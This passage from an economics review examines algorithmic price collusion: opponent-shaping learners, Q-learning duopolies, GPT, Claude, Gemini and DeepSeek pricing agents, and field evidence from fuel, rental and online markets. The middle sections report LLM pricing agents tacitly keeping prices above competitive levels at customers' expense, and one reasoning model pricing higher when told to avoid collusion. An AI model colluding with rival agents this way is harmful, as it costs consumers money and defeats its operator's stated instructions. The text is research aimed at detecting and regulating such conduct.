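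Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, call such behaviour "arrogant" and illustrate it with two people on a tandem who face opposite directions. Each likes to pedal forwards, but both suffer if they push against each other. Without shaping, their combined push settles at 1. Each LOLA player expects the other to ease off in response to a harder push, so both push harder. With a step size of 0.1, their combined push settles at 1.33 and their average loss rises from 0 to 0.44.

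The two pricing firms profit from the same error only because their prices are strategic complements. If they instead chose quantities of an identical product, LOLA could make the market more competitive, because each firm would expect its rival to cut output when it raised its own. With η = 0.5 and the price equal to 1 minus combined output, each would produce 0.4 units, and the price would be 0.20 instead of the Cournot price of 0.33.

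Letcher and colleagues' remedy, stable opponent shaping, mixes LOLA with an older method, LookAhead. A LookAhead learner also predicts its opponent's next step but assumes that its own choice cannot affect that step, so its conjectured slope is zero. The mixture reduces the shaping term where it conflicts with LookAhead and shrinks it to zero near a resting point. They prove that, with small enough steps, the method converges to stable resting points of the original game if it starts near them. For two firms that each choose a single price, this leads back to 0.77. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the method still learns tit-for-tat, since players who remember past moves can sustain cooperation without misjudging each other.

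Another remedy is to correct the assumption itself. A firm could assume that its rival uses LOLA, or that its rival assumes that it uses LOLA, and so on. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, show that this sequence does not always converge. Their method trains two neural networks to find steps f_1 and f_2 that fit each other directly:

f_1 = η × ∂/∂p_1 of V_1(p_1, p_2 + f_2)

and the same for firm 2. Each firm then predicts the other's step correctly.

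If the two firms' steps depend linearly on prices, we can solve these equations by hand. With η = 0.5, both firms move straight to a price of 0.77 wherever they start, and each correctly expects the other to. For any η up to 1, the price is at most 0.81, so correct predictions remove most of the price increase that LOLA produced.

Economists' consistent conjectures lead to a higher price, 0.99, because they describe how a rival responds to a price that the firm keeps in place, as in the earlier rounds of mutual revision. A COLA firm instead expects its rival to foresee that the firm will soon move its price back, so the rival has less reason to follow.

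Researchers had suspected that LOLA drifts away from stable resting points because it is inconsistent. Willi and colleagues prove that consistent learners can also drift away, as the price of 0.81 illustrates. However, COLA converges for a wider range of step sizes than LOLA. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it reaches nearly the highest total payoff, though not through tit-for-tat.

### Cooperation at the customers' expense

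Willi and colleagues call COLA's solutions "prosocial", and Foerster and colleagues want self-driving cars and similar systems to learn reciprocity. These goals make sense where the players are the people affected. In the pricing example, however, two LOLA firms pricing at 0.95 together gain 0.17 over the Nash price, while their customers lose 0.27 in consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to them and what they pay. At the joint-profit price, the firms gain 0.48 and customers lose 1.14. A researcher who measures success by the players' total payoff would count both price increases as improvements.

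A newer form of opponent shaping raises the same problem. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues published in 2025. It uses each action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation. With two agents, agent 1 replaces its own advantage with

A_1(now) + βγ × (discounted sum of A_1 in past periods) × A_2(now)

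where β sets the strength of the shaping and γ is the discount factor. If agent 1 has recently done better than usual, the second term favours actions that help agent 2. If it has done worse, the term favours actions that hurt agent 2.

With Advantage Alignment, a firm that has lost profit to a rival's price cut learns to hurt that rival, which is close to Harrington's definition of collusion. Among investors, the same kind of retaliation could support cooperation that benefits everyone. The method works with more than two agents and with large neural networks, so technical limits are less of an obstacle than they were for LOLA.

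### Learning from a rival's past prices

A seller that does not know its rival's payoffs can still learn from the rival's behaviour. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, let a newcomer replace one of two trained Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' market. The newcomer has a neural network that uses the last ten periods of prices. It first stores 4,000 observations of the existing market, then keeps its own recent experience in a separate store of 400. When its profit falls below a threshold, it learns more from the recent data.

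The newcomer quickly learned to exploit a rival with a fixed policy. When the researchers temporarily held the rival's price just above the Nash level, the newcomer cut its own price at once and later adapted again. Grondin and colleagues describe this as modelling the rival, but the network estimates only the newcomer's own future rewards, and the newcomer's conjecture about the rival is implicit in those estimates.

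In a second version the newcomer also valued its rival's success, and prices quickly became collusive. This result does not need a conjecture. If each firm in the running example adds w times its rival's profit to its own objective, both charge

1 / (1.3 - 0.7w)

which is the price of firms with a conjectured slope of w. Prices alone cannot reveal whether a firm expects its rival to follow or cares about its rival's profit.

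Grondin and colleagues also repeated Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut using two ordinary Q-learners and got the same result. But when they forced one program to raise its price, the other again responded with a cut. They suspect that the programs simply return to their usual prices after any disturbance. Their result, an average over 80 runs, cannot settle this, but it weakens the case for interpreting every price cut after a disturbance as punishment.

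### Language models that set prices

Large language models can write down their reasons, which might reveal a conjecture directly. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 compete in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention collusion or the demand function.

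Fish and colleagues compared two prompts in 21 runs each. Both asked for the highest long-run profit. The first added that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the Nash price of 1.47. The average price was 1.69 with the second prompt and clearly higher with the first, sometimes above the 1.92 that maximizes joint profit. When they repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, the average price was 1.79 and the profit index was about 0.43.

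The agents reacted only weakly to each other. Under the first prompt, an agent changed its price by 0.10 for each unit its rival's price had changed in the previous period. Because the agents also adjusted slowly, a lasting one-unit change in the rival's price would eventually move the agent's price by 0.20. Under the second prompt, these figures were 0.02 and 0.03. By the conjectural formula for this market, a price of 1.69 is best for a firm that expects its rival to match 46% of any price change. If the agents set prices on this expectation, they greatly overestimated the average reaction. They may have expected a stronger response to large price cuts, which a regression on mostly routine price movements would miss.

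### Do stated fears move prices?

If a written belief is the conjecture behind a price, it should help predict the price, and changing the belief should change the price. Fish and colleagues tested both. They split the plans into 88,419 sentences, of which only 239 mentioned a price war, nearly all as something to avoid. As expected, more of these sentences, about 60%, came from the prompt that led to higher prices.

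For the second test, Fish and colleagues returned to an early period of a finished run, erased the agent's plans and insights, and inserted a sentence such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". Across 3,024 trials, inserting such sentences raised the next price by 0.039 on average. Inserting sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The researchers erased the agent's notes in both experiments, so the erasure cannot explain both results. The written plans therefore influence prices, although each effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the Nash price and the joint-profit price.

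This is good causal evidence about plans, but weaker evidence about conjectures. The inserted sentence contains both an instruction and a belief, and an agent that only obeyed the instruction would also charge more. A cleaner test would insert only a prediction, such as that the rival will match any price cut within one period, and compare its effect with that of predicting no reaction. Fish and colleagues did not run this test, and they report the insertion experiments only for GPT-4.

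Instructions also do not always affect prices as their wording suggests. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tests a small DeepSeek reasoning model in the same duopoly. The model charged 1.67 on average when told to maximise profit. When the prompt also told it to avoid collusion, the price rose to 1.90 and the profit index fell from 0.44 to 0.19.

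The evidence on whether patience raises prices is mixed too. The threat of a later price war deters only agents that value future profits. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that language-model agents charge more when the prompt specifies a higher discount factor. But when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 in words to prefer earlier profits, the average price stayed at 1.69, and its plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars.

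### Markets with different language models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* compares words and prices more broadly. Four firms competed for 200 periods, each using the cheapest model from one of four providers with reasoning set to a minimum. The study ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each. With four firms, the Nash price is 1.33 and the joint-profit price is 2.05. In the table, prices and profits come from markets where all four firms used the same model, while the last two columns cover every market the model took part in. The reaction is the share of the price gap between a firm and its cheapest rival that the firm closed in the next period.

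| Model | Average price | Profit index | Reaction after period 30 | Notes mentioning a price war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 4% |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 26% |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 53% |
| GPT | 2.62 | -0.15 | 0.05 | 4% |

DeepSeek wrote about price wars the most but had the lowest prices, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of price wars kept prices high. It may have been describing price wars it was already in. The counts do not distinguish fear from description, so they do not refute Fish and colleagues' result within a single model, but they do show that an agent's vocabulary is a poor guide to its prices when the models differ.

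Opening prices mattered more. Gemini always started at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both adjusted their prices for about 30 periods and then nearly stopped. After that, when a rival newly undercut them by at least a cent, Gemini lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time and Claude 18%. In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, DeepSeek charged 1.79 on average and Gemini 1.85, and DeepSeek earned more. An agent that expected Gemini to punish every small price cut would usually have been wrong.

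Mixing models did not always lower prices. Gemini and Claude together reached a profit index of 0.92, higher than either model alone, while markets with all four models averaged 0.02. GPT kept adjusting towards its rivals' prices, its plans contained no profit calculations, and markets that included it rarely settled.

The clearest mistaken belief appeared in four Gemini markets that stayed at the opening price of 3.00. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. Each earned 0.03, less than half the Nash profit. By the study's demand formula, a firm that alone cut its price to 1.79 would have earned 0.54. Even if all its rivals had matched a cut to 2.05, each firm would have earned 0.20. A firm therefore had reason to cut its price whether it expected rivals to ignore the cut or match it. The agents seem to have called the price an equilibrium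 without testing it or calculating it from a conjecture about their rivals.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* accordingly treats the agents' notes as description and does not alter them. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compares stated reasons with behaviour more systematically. It extracts the stated influences on each agent's decisions from its reasoning and checks whether they help predict its prices. In markets with three firms, GPT-5's stated reasons matched its behaviour best among the models tested, yet its prices were still above the Nash level. Stated reasons can therefore be accurate about which rivals an agent responds to, but a conjecture must also specify what those rivals would do if the agent changed its price.

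*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* argues that, because language models are opaque, measuring outcomes is currently the only feasible way to diagnose collusion. The insertion experiments suggest this is too pessimistic. Researchers could ask an agent to forecast its rival's price for each of several prices it might set, check whether the price it chooses is the most profitable under those forecasts, and then replace the forecasts with others. Neither Fish and colleagues nor *Who Leads and Who Collects* collected such forecasts. Fish and colleagues decided against asking agents for their full strategies because earlier work had found that language models do not reliably report how they would behave in different situations. A forecast about the rival is easier to check, since researchers can restart the market, impose a price cut and see how the rival responds.

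## How to tell a conjecture from a punishment or a learning artefact

Suppose that two programs in the running example charge 1.05 on average. Two firms would charge this price if each expected its rival to follow half of any price change (ν = 0.5). They could also charge it because they expect a price war if either charges less. Two programs without memory might average 1.05 without ever charging it, by jumping together between 0.77 and 1.67 and spending a little under a third of their time at the higher price.

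### What each explanation predicts

In the punishment example, both firms charge 1.05 and respond to any other price with one period at the Nash price. A firm that cuts its price to 0.87, its best reply, earns 0.75 instead of 0.72 but loses 0.13 in the next period. The threat therefore deters the cut if δ, the weight on next period's profit, is at least about 0.26.

| | Conjectured slope of 0.5 | Punishment | Errors in step |
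|---|---|---|---|
| Prices over time | Steady at 1.05 | Steady at 1.05 | Jump between 0.77 and 1.67 |
| Rival's next price if firm 1 cuts to 0.87 | 1.05 if the rival cannot see the cut, 0.97 if it can | 0.77 | No immediate reaction |
| Rival's next price if firm 1 rises to 1.24 | 1.05 or 1.13 | 0.77 | No immediate reaction |
| Average price if δ is zero | 1.05 | 0.77 | 1.05 |

A firm charges 0.97 if it keeps its conjectured slope but redraws its line through the latest prices. This firm is not punishing anyone, but its response still makes the price cut unprofitable. If firm 1 cuts its price once and both firms then follow their usual rule, firm 1's discounted profit falls by about 0.02 at δ = 0.95. An unprofitable price cut is therefore weak evidence of punishment. The rival's response to a price increase is more informative, because a firm with this conjecture would partly match the increase.

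Conjectures and synchronised errors can overlap, because programs that always move in step may settle into a conjectural equilibrium.

### Forced price changes

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated Calvano and colleagues' test, in which one firm is forced to cut its price, on 1,024 pairs of trained Q-learners with learning switched off. The rival also cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices later returned to their old pattern in 98% of pairs. The forced cut lowered the deviating firm's discounted profit in 92% of pairs.

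They then forced one firm to raise its price to the joint-profit level. In 960 pairs the rival again cut its price, from 1.78 to about 1.51 on average. This fits a punishment rule that reacts to any departure, but not a positive conjectured slope. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer another explanation. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible combinations of last period's prices eventually lead back to the same price or cycle, so prices return whatever disturbed them. Even pairs of programs with random tables returned to their old prices in 70% of trials, though they took 14 periods on average instead of 5. A return to the old price is therefore weak evidence about why the firms charge it.

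A stricter test is to calculate the best possible plan against the rival's fixed policy, including plans with several price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this and found that the average program could have raised its discounted profit by 17.5%, and that at least one program could have gained in every pair but one. Calvano and colleagues had found that neither firm could gain in about half of their sessions, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that calculation covered only single price changes. The two studies also trained their programs differently. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the average gain fell to 10.4%, but they trained only five pairs that way. It will remain unclear how often the learned punishments deter price cuts until someone runs the full calculation on a larger sample trained with that rule.

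If the larger gains are typical, these programs resemble Hahn's worker more than their price wars suggest. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso propose that the programs are in a self-confirming equilibrium, in which their expectations about the prices they charge are correct but they have not tested their expectations about a better plan.

The starting price also affects whether an unprofitable price cut is good evidence of punishment. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Ye, 2026) tests deep-learning agents run by run. About 41% of the tested price cuts were unprofitable after 10,000 training steps, when prices were still close to the Nash level, compared with 36% after 50,000 steps, when some agents had learned to punish. Near the Nash price, a cut gains almost nothing, so even a small disturbance afterwards can make it unprofitable. If demand varies, luck can also decide the result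 of a single trial. Ye therefore averaged 1,000 simulations of each cut and compared the result with what the firms would have earned without the cut.

### Unresponsive and unfamiliar rivals

Another test replaces the rival with one that always charges 1.05. If the program keeps learning and still charges 1.05 after a long time, the rival's reactions cannot explain the price, and the program is failing to find its best reply of 0.87. If it moves to 0.87, the result fits all three explanations. A constant price removes both the punishment and the correlation that misled the program about its demand.

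Researchers can switch off learning and test whether a program adapts its prices to different rivals. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired their Q-learners with a scripted rival that charged a high price until it was first undercut, then charged the Nash price forever. The programs started at the high price, but 77% of them undercut this rival within four periods and never returned to cooperation. They had learned to cooperate with one particular partner, but not to recognise a harsher punishment.

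Pairing programs from separate training runs has a similar result. On a scale from 0 at the Nash price to 1 at the joint-profit price, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13. It fell just as far when both programs came from pairs with the same final price. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) also finds that collusion vanishes with unfamiliar rivals. Further learning did not restore it in that study, whereas Calvano and colleagues' programs recovered most of the loss with further learning. Limiting the information on which programs can base their prices can make collusion survive a change of partner.

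A conjecture should survive this test at first. Two newly paired programs that each expect their rival to follow half of any price change will still charge 1.05, because each keeps its own estimate of demand. The collapse therefore counts against a conjecture that programs carry to new rivals, but it does not rule out punishment within the original pairs. Suppose one program returns to 1.67 only after both firms have charged 0.5, and another only after both have charged 0.6. Each can punish a partner that follows the same rule and then return to the high price. If the two are paired and a price cut starts a punishment, the first keeps charging 0.5 and the second 0.6, so neither program's condition for returning to 1.67 is ever met.

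### Changing the experiments

If correlated experiments caused the conjectured slope, the price should fall from 1.05 to 0.77 once the experiments are independent or each seller records its rival's price, as in Light and Wang's model. Neither change removes the incentives behind a punishment, so a price that stays at 1.05 suggests punishment.

Each change can give misleading results, however. Firms that estimate demand from their whole price history may take an extremely long time to correct an old error, so their price can stay high without any punishment. Spontaneous coupling can also persist when firms experiment independently. Large experiments create the opposite problem, because they keep triggering punishments and can make a high price impossible to sustain. A program that is newly given its rival's price may start to punish if it can respond to that price.

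*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists several conditions that earlier work had linked to high prices among programs without memory: little exploration, updating only the estimate for the chosen price, and frequent periods in which both programs choose the same price. Researchers can change these one at a time. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Asker and colleagues did this with programs that ignore future profits, and prices fell to the competitive level once the programs also learned what they would have earned at other prices.

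Restarting exploration is harder to interpret. Douglas and colleagues note that it can undo high prices among simple programs, but it can also help programs with memory learn to punish. In Baek and colleagues' model, high prices can return if the firms explore near those prices again.

### The conduct parameter

Outside the laboratory, economists usually observe prices and sales but not the algorithms. They can then estimate a conduct parameter, which summarises how competitively firms behave. One version is the conjectured slope that would make the observed price optimal. For a firm with unit cost c and sales of q, it is

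ν = (B - q / (p - c)) / C

In the example, the price is 1.05, sales are 0.68 and the cost is zero, so the estimate of the conjectured slope is 0.5. This does not show that the firms hold a conjecture, and the estimate depends heavily on costs. If each unit actually cost 0.37, then 1.05 would be the Nash price and the conjectured slope would be zero.

When costs are unknown, economists often infer conduct from how the price changes with demand. *Conduct parameters and the measurement of market power* (Corts, 1999) shows that this inference can be badly wrong if firms respond to each other over time.

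The example shows why. Suppose A, which measures the strength of demand, changes for one period only, and the firms charge the highest price that their punishment can sustain. At a common price p, undercutting gains a firm

(0.65p - 0.5A)²

The future loss from punishment does not depend on today's demand, so the gain at the highest sustainable price has to stay at 0.034 as A changes. This gives

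p = 0.77A + 0.28

When A rises by one unit, the punishing firms' price therefore rises by 0.77, as the Nash price would. Firms with a conjectured slope of 0.5 would raise their price by 1.05. The punishing firms have no costs and charge 37% more than the Nash price, but an economist who did not know their costs would conclude that they were competing and had a unit cost of 0.37.

### Petrol stations

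Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied the prices of every petrol station in Germany from 2016 to 2018. They did not know which stations used pricing software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed suddenly within four weeks. Because well-run stations might be more likely to adopt, they used the share of adopters in a station's brand to predict its own adoption.

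Adoption raised margins by about 9% on average, but not at stations without a local competitor. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 38% if both adopted and did not change if only one did. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarise a later version of the study in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They report an average increase of about 15%, and of almost 40% where all of the two or three local stations adopted. Estimates have varied widely, and Bichler and colleagues cite one of 28%.

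In markets where both stations had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow an increase. This resembles the kinked conjecture described earlier, except that stations actually do react to price cuts. Both this reaction and a German rule that makes stations publish their prices in real time suggest that the programs can see their rivals' prices. The data cannot show whether the quick cuts are punishments, ordinary price matching or part of the software's original design.

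Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, which Assad and colleagues interpret as time spent learning to collude. A station that changed its price ten times a day would make 3,650 changes a year, far fewer than the roughly 850,000 periods that Calvano and colleagues' programs typically needed. If the stations learned to punish, they used faster software or trained it beforehand. Grondin and colleagues add that stations may have introduced better pricing models at the same time, but this would not easily explain why adoption by only one of two competitors had no effect.

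### Rents and online sellers

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, had better information about who used which software. They collected US property managers' adoption decisions and combined them with data on rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. Adopters charged lower rents and filled more flats than similar non-adopters during the recession of 2008 to 2010, then charged higher rents and filled fewer flats during the recovery. So part of the software's effect was to make rents respond faster to demand.

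Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by estimating demand in ten cities and testing which of two models better explained adopters' rents. For the period before 2017, when RealPage bought its main competitor, the test favoured a model in which users of the same software maximise their joint profit over one in which each maximises its own. It found no significant coordination between users of different software. The estimated effect is 25 dollars a month for each of about 4.2 million homes, which comes to roughly 1.3 billion dollars a year, though they give 1.5 billion. In slides from the same month, they put the effect at 53 dollars and warn that the results are "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

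The result is hard to apply to independent learners because a shared supplier may use data from all its clients. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that pooling information can change prices even without collusion. Correlated price experiments could also affect users of the same software more than users of different software. Because the test compares only two models, it can favour joint profit maximisation even when an intermediate conjectured slope would fit better.

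Musolff finds in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* that Amazon sellers who started using repricing tools cut their prices by 17%, and market prices fell by 10%. Prices rose where sellers used the "resetting" strategies described earlier. Competitors followed these increases, so blind errors cannot fully explain them. But software companies designed the strategies, so the increases are not evidence that programs learned to collude.

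Commercial software may also be less capable than its advertising suggests. *Essays in Applied Microeconomics* (Bramante, 2024) describes an experiment with two real seller accounts on an online marketplace, in which a commercial repricer advertised as using artificial intelligence competed with a scripted seller that always undercut it. The repricer did worse than a simple Exp3 bandit algorithm and also lost to it in direct competition. The experiment covered only one product from one company, but its method lets outsiders control the repricer's rival without seeing the repricer's code.

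### Rules about information and algorithms

Some laws and proposals try to prevent high prices by keeping algorithms from exchanging information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that suppressing all valuable information is incompatible with learning. They consider programs without swap regret, meaning that a program could not, in hindsight, have earned more by replacing every use of one action with another. Such a program generates valuable information if it earns more than any single fixed action would have earned. Its changing choices then reflect useful information about its opponent's behaviour, even though neither sends a message.

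Their proof starts from a simple example with three actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 500 rounds | 0.5 | -1 | 0 |
| Last 500 rounds | -1 | 1 | 0 |

No fixed action earns more than zero in total. A program without swap regret has to choose action 1 throughout the first half, because it cannot predict that the payoffs will change, and this earns it 250. In the second half it can choose action 1 at most 250 more times, because beyond that it would have earned more by replacing every action 1 with action 3. It has to choose action 2 in the remaining rounds, so it earns at least 250 overall.

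Hartline and colleagues extend this to games against smooth learners, which move gradually towards a slightly better action. For any program without swap regret and any smooth learner, there are games in which their play generates valuable information and stays away from a Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not cover programs that test hypotheses and then switch suddenly.

The theorem also concerns specially constructed games, which Hartline and colleagues acknowledge may not be typical. In the running example, mean-based programs approach the Nash price, where neither program can gain from such information. The theorem is therefore a good argument against banning every statistical link between learning programs, but not against a narrower rule that stops competitors from pooling confidential data. Hartline and colleagues recommend closer scrutiny of shared suppliers and of data flows that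 combine competitors' sensitive information.

The alternative is to judge the algorithm by its behaviour. Clark and Ershov, like Sethi, suggest testing algorithms in simulated markets to see whether they punish price cuts. Of the three explanations for a price of 1.05, this test would detect only punishment.

Hartline and colleagues favour statistical tests on data from an algorithm's actual use, with legal protection for algorithms that pass. A test could measure how much more a firm would have earned at another fixed price, given the prices its rival actually charged. In the example this is 0.03 per period for both the conjecture and the punishment, and 0.09 for the synchronised errors, so the test could flag all three without identifying the cause. But to calculate these figures, an authority needs to know what other prices would have earned, and a program that has stopped experimenting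 produces little data on that.
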